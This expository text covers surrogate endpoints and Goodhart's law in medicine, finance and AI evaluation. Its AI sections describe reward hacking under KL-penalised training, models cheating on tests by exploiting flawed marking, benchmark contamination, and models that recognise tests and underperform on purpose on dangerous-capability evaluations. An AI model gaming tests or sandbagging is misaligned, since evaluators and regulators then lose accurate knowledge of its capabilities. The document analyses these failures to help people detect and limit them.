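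The diabetes drug Jardiance had a better result. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a study found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke. Using the surrogate got patients a beneficial drug sooner. But this doesn't prove that lower glucose prevented the deaths. The drug might also protect the heart in some other way, so another drug that lowered glucose by the same amount might not prevent any deaths.

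### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a surrogate can replace an outcome. He wanted a trial that found no effect on the surrogate to be a valid test of whether the treatment had no effect on the outcome. Let λ(t) be the hazard rate of the outcome at time t, S(t) the surrogate up to that time, Z the treatment and F(t) the record of which patients have already had the outcome or left the trial. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give his conditions as

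λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

E[λ(t | S(t)) | Z, F(t)] ≠ E[λ(t | S(t)) | F(t)].

The first condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their risk. The second means that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The third means that if the treatment affects the surrogate, it must also change the average risk.

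In practice, researchers check four things, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, set out. The treatment must significantly affect the surrogate, the treatment must significantly affect the outcome, the surrogate must significantly affect the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the whole effect of the treatment. To check the last of these, they can fit

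outcome = a + bZ + cS + error

and see whether b is zero. A small trial can easily fail to find a b that exists. If the estimate is 0.5 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, the data are compatible with no remaining effect and also with a large one.

A bigger trial won't solve the problem of common causes, because only the treatment is randomized and something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose higher values of both are better, and half of patients are frail and half are robust. Robust patients score one point higher on the surrogate than frail patients, and treatment adds one point for everyone.

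| Patient | Surrogate | Outcome, case A | Outcome, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, untreated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust, untreated | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Frail, treated | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robust, treated | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In case A, each point on the surrogate adds 1 to the outcome, and being robust adds another 2. The treatment improves everyone's outcome by 1, entirely through the surrogate, yet the surrogate fails Prentice's test. Among patients with a surrogate of 1, the untreated ones have an outcome of 3 and the treated ones have an outcome of 1. The treatment looks harmful in this comparison only because the untreated patients are robust and the treated ones are frail.

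In case B, the surrogate passes. Treated and untreated patients with a surrogate of 1 both have an outcome of 2, and the outcome is always twice the surrogate. But each point on the surrogate subtracts 1 from the outcome, while being robust adds 3 and treatment adds 3 directly. The treatment works despite its effect on the surrogate. A second drug that raised the surrogate by one point and did nothing else would make every patient worse off by 1, even though the first trial seemed to validate the surrogate.

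Later definitions tried to state the causal requirement more directly. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) review two of them in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*. Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002 that if a treatment would leave a patient's surrogate unchanged, it should also leave the outcome unchanged. This is hard to check because each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody sees what the surrogate would have been otherwise. In 2004, Lauritzen proposed the strictest version, in which the treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Chen and colleagues showed in 2007 that even when this holds, a treatment that improves the surrogate can make the outcome worse.

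### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make outcomes worse on average even when it improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the **surrogate paradox**. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) traces it to three possible causes.

*The treatment has a direct harmful effect.* If a drug raises the surrogate by 2 points, and each of those points improves the outcome by 1, patients gain 2 points. But if the drug also worsens the outcome by 3 points through another route, they end up 1 point worse off, and the harm can't be detected from the surrogate.

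*A common cause explains why the surrogate predicts the outcome.* This is why the second drug in case B fails. Among untreated patients, a higher surrogate value goes with a better outcome only because robust patients have both.

*The treatment improves the surrogate in people who gain little from it and worsens it in people who lose a lot.* Suppose it raises S by 1 in 75% of people and lowers it by 1 in the other 25%. Each unit of S is worth 1 to people in the larger group and 4 to people in the smaller one. Then

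average effect on S = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.5

average effect on the outcome = 0.75 × 1 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) × 4 = −0.25.

In this example, every unit of S helps everyone, and the treatment acts only through S. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in these terms, with a positive average effect of the treatment on S and of S on the outcome, but a negative average effect of the treatment on the outcome.

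The reason is that the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. If a is the treatment's effect on a person's S and b is the worth of a unit of S to that person, then

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

Here the averages are 0.5 and 1.75, so multiplying them predicts a gain of 0.875. But S falls for the people with the largest b, which makes the covariance −1.125 and the true effect −0.25. If b were the same for everyone, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the true effect.

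*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns VanderWeele's three causes into questions to ask about any surrogate, and suggests having more confidence in the surrogate if the answer to each is "probably not". Answering them takes judgement, but knowing how a drug works can often help more than analysing another dataset.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Three conditions together guarantee that a treatment doesn't make the average outcome worse. Among patients with a surrogate value of s, the average outcome is f₁(s) for treated patients and f₀(s) for untreated patients.

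1. The average outcome never falls as the surrogate rises, in at least one of the two groups.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, so that for every value s, at least as many treated as untreated patients score above it.
3. At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: f₁(s) ≥ f₀(s).

Ma and colleagues credit the first and third to Wu and colleagues (2011). The proof uses the same split into movement and drift as before, with two groups of patients in place of two dates. If S₁ and S₀ are the surrogates in the treated and untreated groups, the treatment's average effect on the outcome is

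[E f₀(S₁) − E f₀(S₀)] + [E f₁(S₁) − E f₀(S₁)].

The first bracket is movement along f₀. It can't be negative if f₀ never falls and the treatment shifts the whole distribution upward. The second bracket is drift that the treatment causes, and the third condition keeps it from being negative. If only f₁ is known never to fall, the same argument works with movement measured along f₁.

An increase in the average surrogate isn't enough for the second condition. If everyone in the 75/25 example started with S = 5, treatment would leave a quarter of them at 4, where there had been nobody before. A researcher who looked at the whole distribution would see the problem. But the two groups might start at different levels:

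| Group | Share | Surrogate, untreated | Surrogate, treated | Outcome, untreated | Outcome, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 75% | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Smaller | 25% | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Now the share of patients with a surrogate of 6 rises from 25% to 75%, and nothing in the distribution suggests that anyone's surrogate has fallen. The outcome also rises with the surrogate in both the treated and the untreated. Only the third condition fails, because treated patients do worse than untreated ones at a surrogate of 5 (4 against 5) and at a surrogate of 6 (6 against 8).

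Whether researchers can test the conditions depends on what a trial records.

| Condition | Earlier trial with surrogate and outcome | New trial with surrogate only |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rises with the surrogate | Testable | Not testable |
| Whole distribution shifts upward | Testable | Testable |
| Treated do no worse at any fixed surrogate | Testable | Not testable |

Hsiao and colleagues object that passing all three tests in the earlier trial protects the new one only if f₁ and f₀ are exactly the same in both, which they consider unlikely. They propose measuring how far these curves would have to change before an apparent benefit became a harm. They also note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment that fails one of them may still be beneficial.

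The conditions can rule out harm on average, but not harm to individual patients. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never harms anyone, and the surrogate satisfies Prentice's main condition. Treatment raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but it does so by helping 26.5% of patients and harming 23.5%. They compare this with the blood thinner warfarin, which prevents strokes in many patients but causes fatal bleeding in some. A health service that treats thousands of people might accept a small average gain, but a single patient would want to know whether the treatment would help or harm them.

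### Comparing effects across many trials

Researchers can ask whether treatments with larger effects on a surrogate have had larger effects on the outcome. This question compares whole trials, whereas asking how the surrogate relates to the outcome within one trial compares individual patients. Hughes and colleagues credit Buyse and colleagues (2000) with separating the two questions. Researchers often report an R² for each, which is the share of the variation in the outcome, or in the treatment effects on it, that the surrogate accounts for.

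A surrogate can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains this for cancer drugs that also have lethal side effects. Suppose each point of improvement in the surrogate adds a month of life. If side effects shorten life by two months regardless of the improvement, drugs that improve the surrogate more still lead to longer survival. If side effects shorten life by one month for each point of improvement, they cancel the gain, and even a large improvement in the surrogate adds nothing to survival.

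To measure the relation between trials, researchers regress each trial's effect on the outcome on its effect on the surrogate. For example, suppose five trials of different drugs raised a surrogate by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and prevented 1, 1, 4, 4 and 7 deaths per thousand patients. If we treat these figures as exact, the best-fitting line is

deaths prevented = −1.1 + 0.75 × (effect on surrogate),

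with an R² of 0.89. The line crosses zero at about 1.5 points, but a new drug may fall above or below the line. A drug that raises the surrogate by 4 points should prevent 1.9 deaths, with a 95% prediction interval from −1.5 to 5.3, so it could also cause deaths.

The **surrogate threshold effect** is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval lies above zero. In this example it is about 5.9 points, four times the value at which the line crosses zero. Much of the difference comes from having so few trials. With 20 trials and the same slope and scatter, the threshold would fall to about 4.2. A company could use the threshold before starting a trial to judge whether its drug is likely to move the surrogate far enough to be convincing.

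Researchers can also check the predictions directly. For each trial, Bujkiewicz and colleagues hide the effect on the outcome, predict it from the effect on the surrogate and the results of all the other trials, and see whether the true result falls inside the predicted interval. This is a much better test than a high correlation among patients, because researchers will use the surrogate to make the same kind of prediction in a new trial.

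However, all these methods assume that the next treatment works like the earlier ones. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, show why this assumption matters. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports that their effects on one surrogate for overall survival correlated only modestly with their effects on survival (0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81). It suggests that progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse, misses the longer-term benefits of these drugs. Doctors who relied on a surrogate here could reject a treatment that works.

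A surrogate's failure in one group of patients may not carry over to others either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the CAST result to many heart conditions the trial never studied. CAST showed that the drugs were dangerous for a high-risk group of patients after a heart attack. This is good reason for caution with similar patients but weaker evidence about others.

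### Causes of a change in score

Whether a change in a score reflects a change in risk depends on what caused it. Suppose a borrower's missed payments can fall either because the borrower's income rises, which lowers the risk of default by 2 percentage points, or because the lender postpones payments, which leaves the risk unchanged. If higher incomes caused 90% of the falls in a bank's past records, the average fall in missed payments came with a 1.8-point drop in risk. If the bank then offers postponement to everyone, and higher incomes cause only 10% of the falls, the same improvement in the score comes with an average drop of only 0.2 points. An estimate based on the old records would be too high, even though the records are accurate, because the mix of causes has changed.

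Evaluators of AI models have the same difficulty. A model's score on a biology test might rise because its developer trained it on more laboratory protocols or fixed a fault in how it formatted its answers. The first change could make the model more dangerous, while the second might affect only the score. Someone who benefits from a better score has a reason to look for changes of the second kind, but such changes can also happen by accident. The score is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs to know what the developer changed.

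## What happens when someone gains from a higher or lower score?

When money or permission depends on a score, people look for the easiest way to change it, and that may leave the risk unchanged. Three researchers described this problem in the 1970s, each in a different setting.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each central bank tended to pick the measure that had followed national income most closely. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) cited an earlier paper's conclusion that such relations were accurate enough to guide policy. By 1975, many of these relations no longer held.

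The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the measures central banks had chosen as targets seemed to fail the worst. At a conference in Sydney, he remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, though people more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

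In *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls his remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and high inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed the relations anyway. Choosing the measure with the best past record also makes some disappointment likely, because part of that record is probably luck. But he gives two reasons to expect the pattern elsewhere. People adjust their behaviour to meet a target meant to influence them, and the officials who set the target want to claim success.

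Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, private contractors hired to teach struggling pupils earned more if test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Some police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. This made the statistics less accurate and the sentences less just.

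In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of models fitted to past data for predicting the effects of new policies. Such models reflect how people made decisions under the old policy, and people decide differently once the policy changes. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. A government that raised inflation to create jobs couldn't rely on this, because workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust wages and prices. Lucas accepted that the same models might make good short-term forecasts. A bank's default model can likewise work well until lenders start choosing loans to get good scores from it.

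In all three cases, using the score causes the mapping from score to outcome to drift.

### How much of a gain is real?

Selecting on a score exaggerates progress even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose a developer trains many versions of an AI model and releases the one with the best safety score. Let R be a version's true safety, so that higher is better, and let S = R + noise. If R and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

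expected R = S × (variance of R) / (variance of R + variance of noise) = S/2.

On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 versions will score about 4.6, but its true safety will be about 2.3. Half the apparent gain is real, however many versions the developer tries.

The result is very different if the noise is occasionally enormous. Suppose R is as before and the noise is zero for 999 versions in 1,000, but the remaining version has memorised the test's answers and gains 20 points. The overall correlation between S and R is still about 0.85.

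| Versions the developer keeps | Average true safety |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 10% by score | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but almost all versions in the top 0.1% memorised the answers and are no safer than average. The developer would have done better to choose at random from the top 1%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that whether this happens depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. With an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding a value falls by a constant factor each time the value rises by a fixed amount. A power-law tail is much thicker, because the probability falls by a constant factor only each time the value doubles. They assumed that the noise was independent of the true quantity and examined the highest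 scorers as selection became stricter.

| True quantity | Noise | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between score and true quantity fades very slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The true quantity stops improving but doesn't fall |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The true quantity improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
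| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The score remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail | Among top scorers, a higher score goes with a lower true quantity |

They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless and a strong one when it does harm. It does harm because cases with a worse true quantity need more noise to reach the same cut-off, and when the noise follows a power law, a case that needed more noise tends to overshoot by more. For one of their power laws, if the cut-off is 10, the cases above it with a true quantity of 0 score 16.7 on average, and those with a true quantity of 1 score 16.0.

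El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half the candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is often too cautious. In the memorisation example, selecting the top 1% worked well despite a correlation of only 0.85. In one of their own cases, with two power laws, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million, while the rule set the limit at one in 256.

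Selection can also do more harm than the table shows if the noise depends on the true quantity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the noise had thicker tails where the true quantity was lower, and stricter selection made the average true quantity fall without limit. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the noise tended to be larger where the true quantity was small, and selection did more damage when the noise had a thinner tail. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how the noise arises as well as how thick its tails are.

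El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated how such errors might arise. In their simulation, an algorithm recommended content to a user whose tastes shifted towards what they had already seen. The measure of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, but it underestimated how fast tastes shifted. Out of 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the one with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that a model this simple isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

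### Does it help to limit how far a model can change?

AI developers often train language models to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

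Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Some language models could then get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no penalty, even though their answers were no more useful than before.

A language model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely giving answers with extremely high rewards. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer earns a reward above x is 1/x². If 1% of the model's answers earn rewards above 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If instead 0.01% of its answers earn rewards above 100,000, the average also rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.001. With an exponential tail, where the chance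 is e⁻ˣ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so making the high-reward answers rarer and more extreme would not reduce it.

Relaxing the penalty makes answers more and more useful if errors and usefulness are both light-tailed, errors are independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of text that would earn unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, and later reward models may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the failure that heavy tails cause, because no answer could then earn an extremely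 high reward.

### When can a better score never mean a worse outcome?

A stronger guarantee would be that no possible change could improve the score while making the true outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that this is almost impossible for a system that can choose freely how to act. They call two objectives hackable if they rank any two ways of behaving in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

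One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the objectives are hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the other two. If it gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another for the robot but lower for the owner.

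But suppose the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, it earns an average of 0.5 points, and the owner gets 0.5 points of value. If it always cleans the kitchen, it earns no points, and the owner gets 1 point of value. The robot's objective therefore favours the behaviour that is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if every way of behaving is available, including random ones, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank all behaviours identically or one of them scores every behaviour the same. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that reward depends only on the current situation and action, and that objectives are compared by average total reward. It still holds if the system considers only behaviours that are close to the best by one of the objectives.

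Skalse and colleagues found that, for a finite list of behaviours, any true objective has a different, non-constant proxy that never reverses its rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the behaviours must not all lie along a single line. If a robot's options differ only in how often it cleans the attic, any non-constant objective must rank them either in the true order or in the exact reverse. Even where a safe proxy exists, its designer would need to know a good deal about the true objective to recognise it.

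A single reversal is enough to make a pair of objectives hackable, which Skalse and colleagues admit may be too strict. A robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward would be higher for washing dishes. They stress that a hackable objective need not lead to bad behaviour in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as hacking its reward only if it ends up worse by the true objective than some ordinary starting point, such as typical human driving for a system that controls cars. This definition seems closer to what most users of a proxy want to know.

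### Mortgages that lenders meant to sell

In lending, a score can stop tracking risk even if no one changes the score. The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied this in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using records of US subprime mortgages that were issued between 1997 and 2006 and that lenders had sold to investors. Securitisation, the practice of pooling loans and selling investors claims on the repayments, grew rapidly over this period.

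Investors could see only the information that lenders reported, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender who keeps a loan also wants to know whether the borrower's job is secure, but one who plans to sell it has little reason to find out, because the answer won't change the price.

Rajan, Seru and Vig first looked at interest rates. When lenders use unreported information, borrowers with the same reported figures often pay different rates, and the rates help predict who will default. As securitisation spread, the reported figures explained more of the variation in interest rates, and the rates became worse at predicting default. This suggests that lenders had stopped using unreported information, or had stopped collecting it.

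The researchers then fitted a statistical model of default to loans from the early years, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were largest for borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most, including those with low credit scores and small down payments.

Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage. Half have secure jobs and a 4% risk of default, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 16% risk. A lender who checks jobs and lends only to the first group will record a default rate of 4% at this score. If the lender stops checking and lends to everyone, the rate rises to 10%. The applicants and their scores are the same, but the earlier 4% rate reflected the lender's job checks as well as the score.

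Lenders' behaviour may not explain all of the error, because falling house prices also raised defaults towards the end of this period, especially among borrowers with small down payments. But lenders set interest rates before those defaults, so the change in rates is better evidence that lenders were using less information. The same change in lending may help explain the drift that Demyanyk found in subprime borrowers' scores between 2005 and 2007.

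Refitting the model every year would have helped only partly. Defaults take time to appear, so a model fitted to completed records always describes lenders' earlier behaviour.

### Inflated scores in AI

AI developers use test results to attract customers and investors, so they gain from high scores on most tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, scores models on 500 real software problems by running tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that, of 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

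These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. A model that remembered the published solutions could pass those tests and score higher. If newer models have seen more of the answers, a rise from 80% to 90% might reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI competes on such tests and has an interest in which ones people trust, but other researchers can check individual problems for these faults.

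A model can also cheat during the test, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

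The higher figure is about 24 times the lower. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal a year and a half of progress. Neither figure establishes what the model can do, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. An evaluator who wants to compare models over time can at least apply the same counting rule to all of them and report the estimates under both extremes. But if newer models cheat more often, the trend will still depend on the rule.

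### When a low score is worth having

The incentive reverses when a high score leads to restrictions. If a model does well on a test of hazardous capability, its developer may have to add safeguards or delay its release. A bank likewise sets aside less money when it estimates a lower probability of default. Campbell mentioned rumours that some education programmes gave pupils their first test in a way that kept scores down, so that later gains would look larger.

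A developer could get a low score by testing with too little effort, but the model's behaviour can also lower it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models could distinguish tests from real use, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has since become more common for models to tell the two apart, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

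A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it. But in 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on tests of harmless knowledge. They deliberately induced this behaviour, so the result shows that it is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

Underperformance weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Suppose half the models an evaluator tests are dangerous. Dangerous models that do their best get a low score 10% of the time, and safe models get one 95% of the time. If 30% of the dangerous models underperform and always get a low score, the evaluator should revise as follows:

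| Result | Chance the model is dangerous if all do their best | Chance if 30% of dangerous models underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 9.5% | 28.0% |
| High score | 94.7% | 92.6% |

A high score still indicates nearly the same risk as before, but the risk after a low score has almost tripled. When people gain from high scores instead, a low score is fairly believable and a high one needs checking.

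### Limiting the damage

Incentives usually weaken a proxy only partly. Credit scores still ranked subprime borrowers correctly within each year of the mortgage boom, even though the risk at a given score rose. If every developer's training inflates its model's score by 5 points, the ranking stays correct, and only comparisons with a fixed threshold or an earlier date are wrong. The ranking fails when some developers inflate their scores more than others. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect a relation to change, but we need data to find out how much it changes under a particular policy.

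McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, collected ways to protect AI tests from this and other problems. They reviewed 26 tests and listed 57 ways a test could mislead its users, along with 196 remedies. Their estimates of how much each remedy helps are expert judgements rather than measurements, but useful for comparing options.

Keeping the questions or answers secret makes it harder to train a model on them. If a test has a public part and a hidden part of equal difficulty, the gap between a model's scores on the two parts roughly measures inflation. A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the hidden ones has probably gained about 15 points from exposure to the public questions. But outsiders can't check the hidden part for faulty questions. McGregor and colleagues note that an open test helps researchers improve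 models faster, so secrecy makes most sense for tests that inform decisions about safety.

Keeping a test secret works less well if developers can take it as often as they like. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally able versions of a model on a hidden test of 100 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best version will score about 59% by luck alone. McGregor and colleagues rate the severity of unlimited testing at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimate that restricting on-demand testing makes the problem 70% less likely.

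Test makers can also replace questions regularly, before too many leak, and run old models on each new edition to keep the editions comparable.

Several different measures are harder to manipulate at once than a single measure. In the earlier example with equal normal variances, half the apparent gain from selection was real. If the developer selects on the average of k measures whose noise is unrelated, the real share rises to k/(k + 1), or 80% with four measures. To screen out the rare version that has memorised a test, requiring a high score on each of two tests works better than averaging the scores. If one version in 1,000 has memorised each test, independently of the other, only one in a million will have memorised both. But four tests built from the same public questions may fail together, and combining them would give false confidence.

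Campbell thought using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that the management scholar V. F. Ridgway doubted it. Campbell also argued for having outsiders do the checking. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test.

Hiding the questions does little to prevent deliberate underperformance, because a model can get a question wrong without having seen it before. Comparing different measures can still help. For example, if a model fails easy questions about a dangerous subject but correctly answers harder ones about a closely related harmless subject, the evaluator has a reason to distrust the low score.

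## Do training compute and general capability indexes track hazardous capability in AI models?

Developers can inflate or depress a test score, so lawmakers have looked for a number harder to manipulate. The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

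A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A test can't give such an early warning, because there is no model to test yet. Compute also costs almost nothing to calculate. And a developer would struggle to hide most of it, since a large training run needs thousands of chips and leaves a trail of invoices and electricity bills.

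### The same compute buys more ability each year

The presumption relies on two links: more compute gives a model more general ability, and more general ability makes it more hazardous. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the first link. They estimated a general capability score C for each model from its test results and related it to training compute F:

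C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the gain from everything else that improves a model, such as better training methods and data. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39, more than a third of the gap between those two scores.

When b rises, the same amount of compute produces more ability. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, close to the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models in 2024. After two years, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations matches an earlier one trained with 9 × 10²⁵. A developer could also match an earlier 10²⁵-operation model with only 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the EU's threshold.

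The 2025 estimate is higher and less certain. Ho and colleagues first estimated k, at 0.168, from families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so that b was the same within each family. They then calculated b for the leading models at each date and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. Each year's rise in b lets a developer reach the same C with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

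The estimates of k, the factor by which compute needs fall each year, come from only three model families, all in Meta's Llama series. Two families implied a four- or fivefold fall, and the third implied a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from 1 (no fall) to 50.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years, a 10²⁵ model matches an earlier model of | Compute that now gives the ability 10²⁵ once gave |
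|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²¹ |

To keep the compute threshold at the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower it every year, without knowing by how much. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when improvements in algorithms or hardware make this necessary. But the Act also ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. A fixed level of ability seems more relevant to hazardous capability, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears.

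Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and that better methods and data alone would have raised it by about 0.3. If so, more than half of the yearly gain would have happened with no increase in compute.

Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to a year of progress among leading models.

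Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, weakens the link further. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the compute used in the final training run may explain little of what these models can do. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, which includes some of the compute behind distilled models. But a developer who trains on answers from another company's model may not know how much compute produced them.

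These errors matter much less when regulators use compute only to decide which developers have to test their models than they would if regulators used it to measure how dangerous a model is. The Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Computation at the time of use

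Training compute is fixed once training ends, but users can still get better results from a model by letting it work longer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new record for capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

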